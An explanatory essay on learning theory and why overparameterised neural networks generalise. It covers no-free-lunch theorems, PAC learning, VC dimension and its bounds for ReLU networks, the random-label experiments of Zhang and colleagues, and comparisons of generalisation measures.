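# Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and VC dimension as explanations of what large neural networks learn

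## What needs explaining when a large neural network generalises?

*Generalisation* means good performance on data outside the training set, and generalisation theory studies why it happens. Large neural networks generalise very well, and researchers still disagree about why. Such a network often has enough adjustable numbers to reproduce almost any labelling of its training examples, including nonsense labellings. The examples therefore don't force training to find a rule that works on new cases, although training usually finds one.

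Four pieces of theory bear on the puzzle: VC dimension, prior probability over functions, Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction. Their roles are different but easy to confuse, so it helps to state the puzzle precisely first.

### Weights, functions and errors

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called its *weights*. Each setting of the weights makes the formula compute one function, such as one that takes an image's pixels and returns a label. The network's design, or *architecture*, therefore defines a map from weight settings to functions. Changing the weights generally changes the function, but the map is many-to-one because different settings can compute the same function.

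Training searches for a good setting of the weights, using a training set, which is a list of inputs paired with their correct outputs, and a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The standard method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), starts from random weights. At each step it takes a small random batch of examples, calculates which small change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and makes that change. Training often takes many passes through the data, called *epochs*. Many recipes add *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that lower the loss keep offsetting the decay.

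*Training error* is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. *Test error* is the same share on new examples from the same source. Practitioners estimate it by holding some data back from training, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes. The *generalisation gap* is test error minus training error. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a network is accurate. A classifier that labels photographs of cats and dogs by tossing a coin is useless, but its gap is zero because it is wrong half the time on both training and new photographs.

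That gives two separate ways to fail. A learner *overfits* when the gap is large: it does well on the training set and much worse elsewhere. It *underfits* when the training error is itself high. (Usage varies. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, takes "overfitting" literally, as fitting the data more closely than one should expect to, and calls the cases where prediction does not suffer "benign". Here the word always implies a large gap.)

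Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, summarises the traditional advice for avoiding overfitting as using a model no more expressive than necessary. Using an *overparameterised* network, one with enough weights to fit its training data exactly in many different ways, goes against that advice.

Such networks do sometimes overfit, which counts against any argument that they can't. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. A model with 300 million weights got worse on held-out text after too many passes through the training text. A model with 1.4 billion weights ended up worse than one with 600 million, even after the step size and number of epochs were tuned for each. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The two largest models did best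 with a setting of 3.2, compared with the usual 0.1, and when weight decay was tuned for each size, every increase in size lowered the loss. Weight decay doesn't always help, though. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), neither of two kinds of language model benefited from it when training went through the text only once.

Kim and colleagues mostly used more weights than tokens, which is unusual for language models. The common recipes they cite use about 20 tokens per weight, or about 2,000 when a model must run with little compute. A network trained this way probably cannot store its training text exactly, so it is not overparameterised in the strict sense. The puzzle is sharpest for networks such as image classifiers, which routinely reach zero or near-zero training error.

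### What a perfect fit leaves open

Zero training error does not determine which function a network has found, because many functions fit the same training data. To make this precise, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, distinguish functions only by the labels they give to the training set and a fixed test set. With C possible labels and T test inputs, C to the power T functions fit the training data perfectly. For ten labels and a thousand test images, that is 10 to the power 1,000 functions. Exactly one of them labels every test image correctly, and the overwhelming majority get about nine in ten wrong. A highly expressive network can represent all or nearly all of these functions.

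Whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data is its *inductive bias*. Bayes' rule offers a clean way to write such a preference down. Let the *prior* P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. The *likelihood* P(S | f) is the probability of the training labels S if f is the true function. The *posterior* P(f | S) is the probability of f once the labels are in:

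P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

When a function has to fit the training data exactly, its likelihood is 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. P(S) is then the sum of the priors of all the functions that fit, which is the chance that random weights get the whole training set right. Every function that fits therefore has posterior P(f)/P(S), and every other function has posterior zero.

So the data strike functions off the list and do nothing else. If one function was a million times more probable than another beforehand, and both fit, it is still a million times more probable afterwards. Any preference among the survivors was there before the first example arrived. (SGD is a different procedure from drawing random weights until some of them fit, and how closely the two agree is a matter for experiment.)

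### Why a uniform prior learns nothing

A learner that tries to avoid bias by giving every function the same prior cannot generalise. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting functions. With n possible inputs and k possible outputs, there are kⁿ functions. Once the true outputs at m inputs are known, the other n − m outputs remain free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible output. Each output therefore has probability 1/k, the same as before any data was seen.

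This is a *no-free-lunch* result. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that under a uniform distribution over target functions, every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs, the same as a blind guess. A held-out test set does not help. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if we randomly draw functions that fit the training data until one also passes the test, that function is still uniformly random on every input outside the training and test sets.

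*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with an example small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, you predict whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. "Expect more of the same" and "expect a change" therefore have the same distribution of mistakes across the eight histories.

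Mingard and colleagues include such an unbiased learner in their experiments. The task has 128 possible inputs, and the learner is trained on 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ yes-or-no functions fit those 64 examples, and a function chosen uniformly at random from these does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

Wolpert, who with Schaffer published the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The obvious objection is to taking a uniform average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives the example of a sky that has been blue for the last thousand years. Under a uniform distribution over its possible colours, the sky is exactly as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. On this view, the theorem concludes that nobody learns because it assumes a world in which learning is impossible. Wolpert replied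 that the burden of justification lies with the user of an algorithm, since as many non-uniform distributions favour algorithm A over algorithm B as favour B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this reply repeats the uniform assumption one level up, by weighting all distributions equally, and that it was Wolpert who had to justify that assumption in the first place.

They seem right about that, but a weaker claim survives their criticism and is enough to create the problem. For every algorithm that maps data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. A learner that succeeds must therefore have a bias that suits its problems. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives this a geometric form. It describes the learner by one list of numbers and the world by another, each with one entry per possible target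 function. The learner's expected performance is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), so it depends on how well the lists align, not on either list alone.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases…*, claim that the alignment between neural networks and real data is fairly general. Labels drawn uniformly at random almost never have a short description, but the data people care about are highly compressible, and neural networks prefer compressible functions. If this is true, it explains a lot about why large networks generalise, but we still need to say what makes one function simpler than another, which is harder than it looks.

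### Two functions through three points

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number. We observe that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and we want to predict what it returns for 0.

By the counting argument, 19¹⁶ functions fit (about 288 quintillion), and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers, with 19¹⁵ for each. Nearly everyone would nonetheless guess f(x) = x, and so answer 0. Now consider

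g(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (modulo 19),

where "modulo 19" means that one keeps only the remainder after division by 19. At 4 the formula comes to −15, which is 4 modulo 19. At 8 it comes to 217, or 8, and at 11 to 790, or 11. So g fits everything that f fits, but g(0) = 9. The construction is no secret: g(x) is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) multiplied out, and the added product vanishes at exactly the three inputs on which anyone has looked. Multiplying that product by a constant from 0 to 18 gives 19 fitting polynomials of degree three or less, one for each possible answer at 0. Even someone who knew that the truth was such a polynomial would have learned nothing about f(0).

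Class size alone does not explain why we should prefer f to g. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three modulo 19, easily enough to overfit three points, but only 361 of them are straight lines, and f is the only line that passes through all three points. Learning theory does guarantee, roughly speaking, that a small class keeps the generalisation gap small. But g also belongs to a class of 361 polynomials, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x², and it is the only one of those that passes through all three points.

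Ebtekar and colleagues built this second class from g with the data already in view, and the guarantee only covers a class fixed in advance. But someone who had chosen those cubics beforehand would have had exactly the same guarantee as someone who had chosen straight lines. Each class also fits the other's data badly. One of these cubics and a straight line can agree on at most three of the 19 inputs, so on a training set of ten points labelled by f the cubics get at least seven wrong, and lines do just as badly on points labelled by g. A small class protects against overfitting, but the theory leaves the user to choose which small class will also protect against underfitting.

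Low degree is not a general answer either. A function that returns 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for everything above is about as simple as a rule gets, but no polynomial of degree three or less matches it on more inputs than the constant 0, which is right on ten out of 19. Defending simple rules because they have worked before is itself an inductive argument and therefore circular, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes. The counting argument applies to past problems as well.

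Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, would say that we never needed to choose a class. We can keep all the cubics, or polynomials of much higher degree, and add a penalty that grows with the degree, so that the learner uses the higher terms only where they are needed to fit the data. Wilson calls this a *soft* inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction, and tested it on three curve-fitting problems of varying complexity. A 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than both an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial and a quadratic, at every size of training set. Wilson concludes that the success of overparameterised models is not peculiar to neural networks or especially mysterious.

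This resolves the apparent paradox, because a learner can have an enormous range of functions available and still generalise if it prefers the right ones. But in the polynomial case somebody wrote the preference in by hand, and an ordinary network has no explicit penalty on complicated functions. Weight decay penalises large weights, which may not be equivalent. We still need to explain where a network's preference comes from and why it suits real data.

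Mingard and colleagues distinguish two questions that people often conflate. The *first-order* question is why overparameterised networks generalise at all. They trace it to Leo Breiman, who asked in 1995 why heavily overparameterised networks don't overfit. The *second-order* question is how to improve a network that already generalises reasonably well, for example through better architecture or tuning. Practitioners mostly care about the second. The two questions overlap somewhat. Weight decay looks like a tuning matter, but Kim and colleagues found that it determined whether a larger model did worse than a smaller one. The subject here is the first-order question. VC dimension measures the capacity of a class of functions, a prior describes which functions a learner prefers, Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a function is, and Solomonoff induction uses that kind of simplicity to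 make predictions.

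## What does VC dimension measure, and what does it guarantee?

A small class of functions keeps the generalisation gap small. To work out how small, we need a definition of successful learning, and the standard one goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Valiant studied yes-or-no rules over a list of true-or-false variables. Examples arrive at random from a probability distribution that the learner doesn't know, and the learner has to return a rule that agrees with the true one on most further examples from the same distribution. It can't always succeed, because a random sample is occasionally freakish. Nor can it get every case right, because some kinds of example are so rare that none will turn up. So Valiant asked for less: with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the rule should miss at most a share 1/h of the positive cases, for any h the user picks. (The rule also had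 to avoid false positives altogether, a condition that suited the classes in the paper and that Valiant was ready to relax elsewhere.)

Later work uses two numbers instead of h: ε for the error and δ for the probability of failure. A class of functions is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if some learner, for every choice of ε and δ, achieves an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs may depend on ε and δ, but not on the target function or the distribution. Valiant also required the learner to finish in a feasible number of steps, which is a separate requirement because a rule can need few examples and still take too long to be feasible to find.

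Valiant uses an urn to illustrate how this guarantee can hold without knowledge of the distribution. The urn holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the types not yet drawn make up less than 1/h of the urn, with probability at least 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. A rare type is easy to miss, but missing it causes few errors because it will be just as rare in later draws.

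### From one function to a million

Take a single function, fixed before anyone has looked at the data, and measure its error on n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading that measurement can be:

P(measured error differs from true error by t or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

If we only care about errors in one direction, the factor of 2 disappears. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that about 15,000 examples then give 95% confidence that the measurement is off by no more than 0.01 in that direction.

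This doesn't apply to the training error of a trained network, because training selected the function for doing well on those examples. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, but that wouldn't show that the person's coin is biased.

The remedy is to cover every function that the learner could have selected. The set of these functions is its *hypothesis class*. Suppose the class has M members. The *union bound* is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that any of the M measurements is off by t or more is at most 2M exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

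n = ln(2M/δ) / (2t²).

With t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a single function needs 18,444 examples and a class of a million functions needs about 87,500. Making the class a million times larger again adds only 69,000 examples, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of M, the number of functions. *Uniform convergence* means that training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, so the two are close whichever function the learner chooses.

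A learner that fits its training data perfectly needs far fewer examples. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, prove this for the case where the true function is in the class. A function with error above ε gets n random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such bad function survives is at most M exp(−εn), so it is enough to have

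n = ln(M/δ) / ε.

For a million functions, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 1,700 examples instead of 87,500. It takes fewer examples because one mistake eliminates a function, whereas the earlier bound required an accurate estimate of each function's error rate.

### Counting labellings instead of functions

A learner that separates points in a plane with a straight line has infinitely many lines to choose from, so M is infinite and both formulas become useless. This happens because the union bound adds up the probabilities of the bad events as if they never overlapped. Hsieh (2019) points out in *VC Dimension* that these events overlap heavily. Two nearly identical lines label almost every point the same way, so if one has a misleading training error, the other very likely does too.

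A class of functions can label m points yes or no in at most 2ᵐ ways, however many functions it contains. The class *shatters* the points if it can produce all 2ᵐ labellings. Its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that it shatters. To prove that the VC dimension is d, we need to find only one set of d points that the class shatters, but we must also show that it shatters no set of d + 1 points.

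The rules that answer yes inside one interval on a line and no outside it form a class with VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can cover both, either one or neither, so the class shatters them. It cannot shatter three points, because no interval covers the outer two while leaving out the middle one. Blumer and colleagues extend the argument to rules that use up to s separate intervals, which have VC dimension 2s. With no limit on the number of intervals, the VC dimension is infinite.

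Half-planes are the rules that label points yes on one side of a straight line and no on the other. They shatter the corners of a triangle, because a line can cut off any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. They don't shatter three points in a row, but one shattered set of three is enough. They can't shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line separates it from those three. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So the VC dimension of half-planes is 3, and for the corresponding rules in n dimensions it is n + 1.

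A class with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension, so VC dimension is not simply a count of parameters. The two numbers do match in some cases. Intervals have two adjustable numbers and a VC dimension of 2, while half-planes have a VC dimension of 3 and are bounded by a line whose equation has three coefficients. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto call the match for lines "just a coincidence".

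Each rule in the class answers yes wherever sin(ωx) is positive, and only the frequency ω can be adjusted. The class can produce any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for as many points as you like. One frequency that works is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first point should get a no, 100 if the second should, 1,000 if the third should, and so on. For yes, no, yes this gives ω = 101π. At 0.1 the sine's argument is 10.1π, which is equivalent to 0.1π, so the sine is positive. At 0.01 the argument is 1.01π and the sine is negative. At 0.001 it is 0.101π and the sine is positive.

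The recipe works for any number of points. At a given point, the terms for smaller points contribute even multiples of π, which leave the sine unchanged. The initial 1 and the terms for larger points together contribute less than 0.2π. The point's own term, if included, contributes exactly π and flips the sign. In effect, the digits of ω list the labels. Conversely, a model can have many parameters and a low VC dimension. A trivial example is a rule that outputs yes above some threshold, which has VC dimension 1 even if we write the threshold as the sum of a thousand adjustable weights.

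### How an infinite class behaves like a finite one

A class of VC dimension d cannot produce every labelling of d + 1 points. It might still produce nearly all labellings of larger sets, in which case the dimension would be of little use. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* rules this out. On m points, such a class produces at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

labellings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For d ≥ 1 and m ≥ d, this is at most (em/d)ᵈ, where e ≈ 2.718, so the count grows like a fixed power of m instead of doubling with each new point. For intervals and three points, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which is every labelling except yes, no, yes. For half-planes and a hundred points, it is 166,751, out of about 10³⁰.

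The proof removes one point at a time. If we delete the entry for one point, x, from every labelling that the class produces on m points, any two labellings that differed only at x become identical. The original number of labellings is therefore the number of distinct labellings left plus the number of these pairs. The distinct labellings are on m − 1 points and still have VC dimension at most d. Those that came from pairs have VC dimension at most d − 1, because if they shattered d of the other points, the class could add x with either label and would shatter d + 1. Repeating this step gives the recurrence of Pascal's triangle, which the sum above satisfies.

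We can't yet put this count in place of M, because a function's true error depends on all possible inputs and not only on the training points. Blumer and colleagues, following Vapnik and Chervonenkis, get round this with an imaginary second sample of n examples. Suppose some function has an error above ε but fits the first sample perfectly. Once n is at least 2/ε, it makes εn/2 or more mistakes on the second sample with probability greater than one half. So we only need to limit the chance of a function that makes no mistakes in the first half of 2n examples and at least εn/2 in the second. All 2n come from the same source, so shuffling them changes none of the probabilities. For any one labelling, the chance that a shuffle sends all of those mistakes to the second half is at most 2 to the power −εn/2. The union bound now runs over labellings of 2n points, and the lemma limits their number.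 The probability that a bad function survives is thus at most

2 × (2en/d)ᵈ × 2^(−εn/2)

for 2n ≥ d. The middle factor grows like a power of n and the last one shrinks exponentially, so the last one wins. In this calculation, an infinite class of VC dimension d behaves like a finite class with (2en/d)ᵈ members.

Solving for n, Blumer and colleagues find that any learner that picks a function from the class and fits its training data perfectly reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ if n is at least the larger of

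(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

For half-planes, with an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 25,000 examples. When the learner doesn't fit the data perfectly, the corresponding limit on the generalisation gap is c√((d + ln(1/δ))/n) for some constant c, and it holds for every function in the class at once. Halving that limit takes four times as much data.

These bounds can be loose even for simple classes. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build", when the true definition is a rectangle on a chart of weight (150 to 185 pounds) against height (5'4" to 6'0"). The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, so it can err only in the region between that rectangle and the true one. The proof places a strip of probability ε/4 along the inside of each side of the true rectangle. If at least one example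 falls in every strip, the error is below ε, and (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough for this to happen with probability at least 1 − δ. With an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this direct argument requires about 1,750 examples. Rectangles have VC dimension 4, for which the general formula requires about 33,000, nearly 19 times as many. The gap isn't surprising, because the formula has to cover every class of that dimension and every learner that fits the data, but it means that the exact figures deserve little weight.

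### Every distribution, including the worst

The bound above shows that finite VC dimension is enough for PAC learnability. Blumer and colleagues also prove the converse for binary classification, that no class of infinite VC dimension is PAC learnable, given a technical condition that practically all classes of interest meet.

The argument repeats the no-free-lunch count on a small set of points. Take d points that the class shatters, and suppose the data consist only of these points, all equally likely. A learner sees n examples, with n less than d. Since the class contains every labelling of the d points, any answer on an unseen point is wrong for half of the functions that fit the examples. Averaged over the possible targets, the learner's error is at least (d − n)/(2d). If the VC dimension is infinite, we can choose d = 2n however large n is, and for some target the average error is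 then at least one quarter. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to d. Blumer and colleagues cite a sharper lower bound, of order d/ε, which is within a factor of log(1/ε) of the upper bound.

The theorem's guarantee holds for every distribution, provided that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same one. Its lower bound concerns the worst distribution and the worst target. An infinite VC dimension therefore shows that no guarantee covers all cases, but a learner may still do well on the data it is given. For example, the class of rules made of any number of intervals has infinite VC dimension, yet Blumer and colleagues give a practical algorithm that learns well from a modest sample whenever the true rule uses few intervals.

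For binary classification, PAC learnability is also equivalent to uniform convergence. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that this equivalence fails in more general settings. For instance, some problems with more than two labels are learnable even though uniform convergence does not hold.

Another of their results bears on what VC dimension can explain. If every function in a class has its output flipped wherever some fixed function f answers yes, the new class shatters exactly the same sets of points as the old one, however complicated f is. This is because a class shatters a set of points when it produces every possible labelling of them, and flipping the same labels in every labelling still gives every possible labelling. Half-planes scrambled by an arbitrary pattern therefore still have VC dimension 3. VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, not how complicated any individual function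 is. This generalizes the example of the two classes of 361 polynomials.

### Paying for capacity

The theory so far requires the user to fix one class, and therefore its size, in advance. *Structural risk minimisation*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in the 1970s, lets the learner choose the size using the training data. The user sets up a sequence of classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ d₃ ≤ …. The learner then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the smallest class containing it.

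The penalty comes from the bound on the generalisation gap. Divide the permitted probability of failure among the classes, giving δ/2 to the first, δ/4 to the second and δ/2ᵏ to the k-th. The shares add up to no more than δ, so by the union bound we can say, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every function in every class k satisfies

true error ≤ training error + c√((dₖ + k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n).

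The learner minimises the right-hand side. Suppose class k consists of rules with up to k intervals, so that dₖ = 2k. With 10,000 examples, taking c = 1 and keeping only the dₖ term for the sake of illustration, the penalty is about 0.014 for one interval and 0.1 for fifty. A rule with fifty intervals has to lower the training error by nearly nine percentage points before the learner prefers it. (One can go further and give every single function its own share of δ, with larger shares for functions that have shorter descriptions.)

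This is a version of the soft bias that Wilson recommends, and it comes with a guarantee. If the sequence of classes eventually includes good approximations to every function, the learner can always move to a class that fits. But Ebtekar and colleagues observe that it can still overfit unless its preference for earlier classes suits the problem. When the true function appears only far along the sequence, the penalty on it is large and the guarantee is weak. The theory also doesn't fix the order of the classes. If we scramble every class by the same arbitrary function f, the classes are still nested and all the penalties stay the same.

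### The VC dimension of a neural network

To apply any of this to a network, we need the VC dimension of the class of functions that its architecture can compute. Most modern results concern networks of *ReLU* units. Such a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, consider the largest VC dimension, d(W, L), that any such network with W weights and L layers can have. They prove that

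c · W L log(W/L) ≤ d(W, L) ≤ C · W L log W

for some constants c and C. Unless the number of layers is nearly as large as the number of weights, the two logarithms differ by no more than a constant factor, so the growth rate is settled. The best earlier lower bounds were of order WL and W log W, and the best upper bounds were of order W² and WL log W + WL².

A deeper ReLU network can have a higher VC dimension than a shallower one with the same number of weights, W. If the units output only 0 or 1, however, the maximum VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth.

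The proof of the lower bound uses the sine wave's trick of hiding labels in the digits of a number. To store a table of labels with n columns and m rows, the network encodes each column as the m binary digits of one weight. Given a column and a row, the first layer picks out the column's weight, and the later layers strip off its digits and output the one for that row. Every possible table corresponds to some setting of the n weights, so the network shatters all nm points. In the simplest version of the construction, with 1,000 columns and 100 rows, a network with 4,202 adjustable numbers and 503 layers can label 100,000 points in every possible way. The extra layers are needed to read the digits. Units that output a single bit can't pass the remaining digits along as one number, which is roughly why depth helps them less.

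The construction also needs enough digits in its weights to store one bit per label. A thousand weights of a hundred binary digits each hold 100,000 bits, enough for 100,000 labels. Weights on a real computer have limited precision, so a simpler bound applies. Shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ different functions, so a class of M functions has VC dimension at most log₂ M. A network with W weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^(32W) functions, so its VC dimension is at most 32W, whatever its depth.

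For large networks this limit can be the tighter one. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million weights and 50 layers. With 32-bit weights, its VC dimension is at most about 800 million. That is less than the 1.25 billion obtained by multiplying weights by layers, and less than the figure of more than a billion in UBC's lecture slides *Is ERM enough?* (2023). Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound doesn't establish how close ResNet-50 comes to the limit, because they prove it only up to a constant and for networks built specially to extract digits.

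## Why does VC dimension not explain large networks?

Applying the VC bound to a real network shows the problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One was a plain ReLU network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 1,735,178 weights. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the photograph shows a cat, the network needs one output instead of ten, which leaves 1,730,561 weights in four layers.

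Bartlett and colleagues also give their upper bound on VC dimension with all its constants, which is about 116 million for this network. The limit for 32-bit weights is lower, at about 55 million. With d = 55 million, n = 50,000 and c = 1, the term c√(d/n) is about 33, so the test error is at most 3,300 percentage points above the training error. This bound is *vacuous* because no error rate can exceed 100%. The formula for learners that fit their data perfectly is no more useful, since it requires about 4.2 billion photographs to guarantee an error below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

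Another of the networks, a small version of Inception, has 1,649,402 weights, so the VC calculation gives it nearly the same 32-bit limit (53 million) as the plain network. But without any measures against overfitting, the small Inception got 14% of the test photographs wrong and the plain network got 48% wrong.

The theorem is still true. It guarantees a small gap when the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples, and we have no reason to think it is small here. The true VC dimension could be far below these upper limits, but for the bound to keep the gap below 50 points, again with c = 1, the VC dimension would have to be under 12,500, less than 1% of the number of weights. Zhang and colleagues' main experiment rules out a value that low.

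### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained the same networks with the same settings. They also tried this on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, using a larger Inception network. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without explicit measures against overfitting:

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
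|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3 (ImageNet) | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Test accuracy was at chance because the labels were random. The small Inception network also reached zero training error when the researchers shuffled each image's pixels in a different order or replaced the images with random noise. It began to fit these inputs sooner than it fitted random labels on real photographs, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of cats do.

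Because the network fits random labels, its true VC dimension is almost certainly above 12,500. Dividing the ten classes into two groups of five turns the random labels into random yes-or-no labels, which the network also fits. If the resulting set of yes-or-no functions had a VC dimension of 12,500 or less, then by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it could produce fewer than one in 10^2,800 of the possible labellings of 50,000 images, and a randomly chosen labelling would almost certainly not be among them.

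Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network can fit any labels on n examples with 2n + d weights, where d is the number of values in each input. The first layer projects the examples onto a line, at different points. Each hidden unit switches on just before one of the examples, so the output on the first example depends on one unit, the output on the second depends on two, and so on. One can then set the output weights one at a time, choosing each to make the output match the next example's label. For CIFAR-10 this takes 102,352 weights, far fewer than the networks in the experiment have.

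One might suspect that *regularisation*, meaning anything added to training to discourage overfitting, is what makes networks generalise on true labels. The usual methods are weight decay, *data augmentation* (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and *dropout* (switching off random units during training). The small Inception network scored 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay, compared with 85.75% without. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 77.84% against 59.80%, but a random guess there scores 0.1%. So regularisation helps, but most of the generalisation remains without it. Nor does it reliably prevent memorisation: with dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. (The small AlexNet is an exception. With weight decay, it failed to fit random labels.)

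If an upper limit on the generalisation gap depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples, and holds for every source of data, it must hold for randomly labelled photographs. These produced a gap of about 90 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so the limit must be at least about 90 points. The limit is the same for true labels, because they change neither the class nor the number of examples, but the small Inception network's actual gap with true labels was 14 points.

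This argument doesn't depend on how the limit was derived, so a cleverer proof won't avoid it. It applies to limits based on VC dimension, the number of weights, or *uniform stability* (how much a training procedure's output can change when one example changes), because none of these measures takes account of the labels. It doesn't apply to limits that depend on the labels or on the particular function that training found, and theorists turned to those next.

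### Measuring the trained network

*Rademacher complexity*, unlike VC dimension, takes the training inputs into account. It measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels of +1 or −1 on those inputs, taking the best agreement any function in the class achieves for each labeling and averaging over many labelings. A class that can match every labeling scores 1, the maximum. Large networks fit random labels, so they score about 1, and the resulting bound is useless unless one narrows the class.

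Norm and margin bounds use the trained weights to narrow the set of functions they consider. The *margin* on an example is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The *spectral norm* of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. A typical bound multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers by a measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting values, then divides by the margin and by √n, where n is the number of training examples. The idea is that if a network separates its training examples by a wide margin without stretching its inputs much, its boundary between labels can't be very intricate. Such a bound can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

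In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures of this and other kinds. They set out to train 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three settings each for depth, width, batch size, step size, weight decay, dropout and optimiser. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same loss, then used Kendall's τ to score how well each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap. τ is 1 if the measure ranks every pair correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair the wrong way round, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

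VC dimension scored −0.25. Deeper networks have a higher VC dimension, but they usually had smaller gaps, and when only depth varied the score was −0.91. A bound based on spectral norms did worse overall, at −0.54. The *path norm*, which adds up the products of weights along every route through the network, scored 0.37. Measures of *sharpness*, which depend on how small a change to the weights can spoil the fit, did best, and one of them scored 0.48. For comparison, the true gaps with a little random noise added scored 0.71.

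A decent score can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.36, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore also varied one setting at a time and averaged the results. The depth-only measure fell to 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the path norm and 0.52 for the best sharpness measure.

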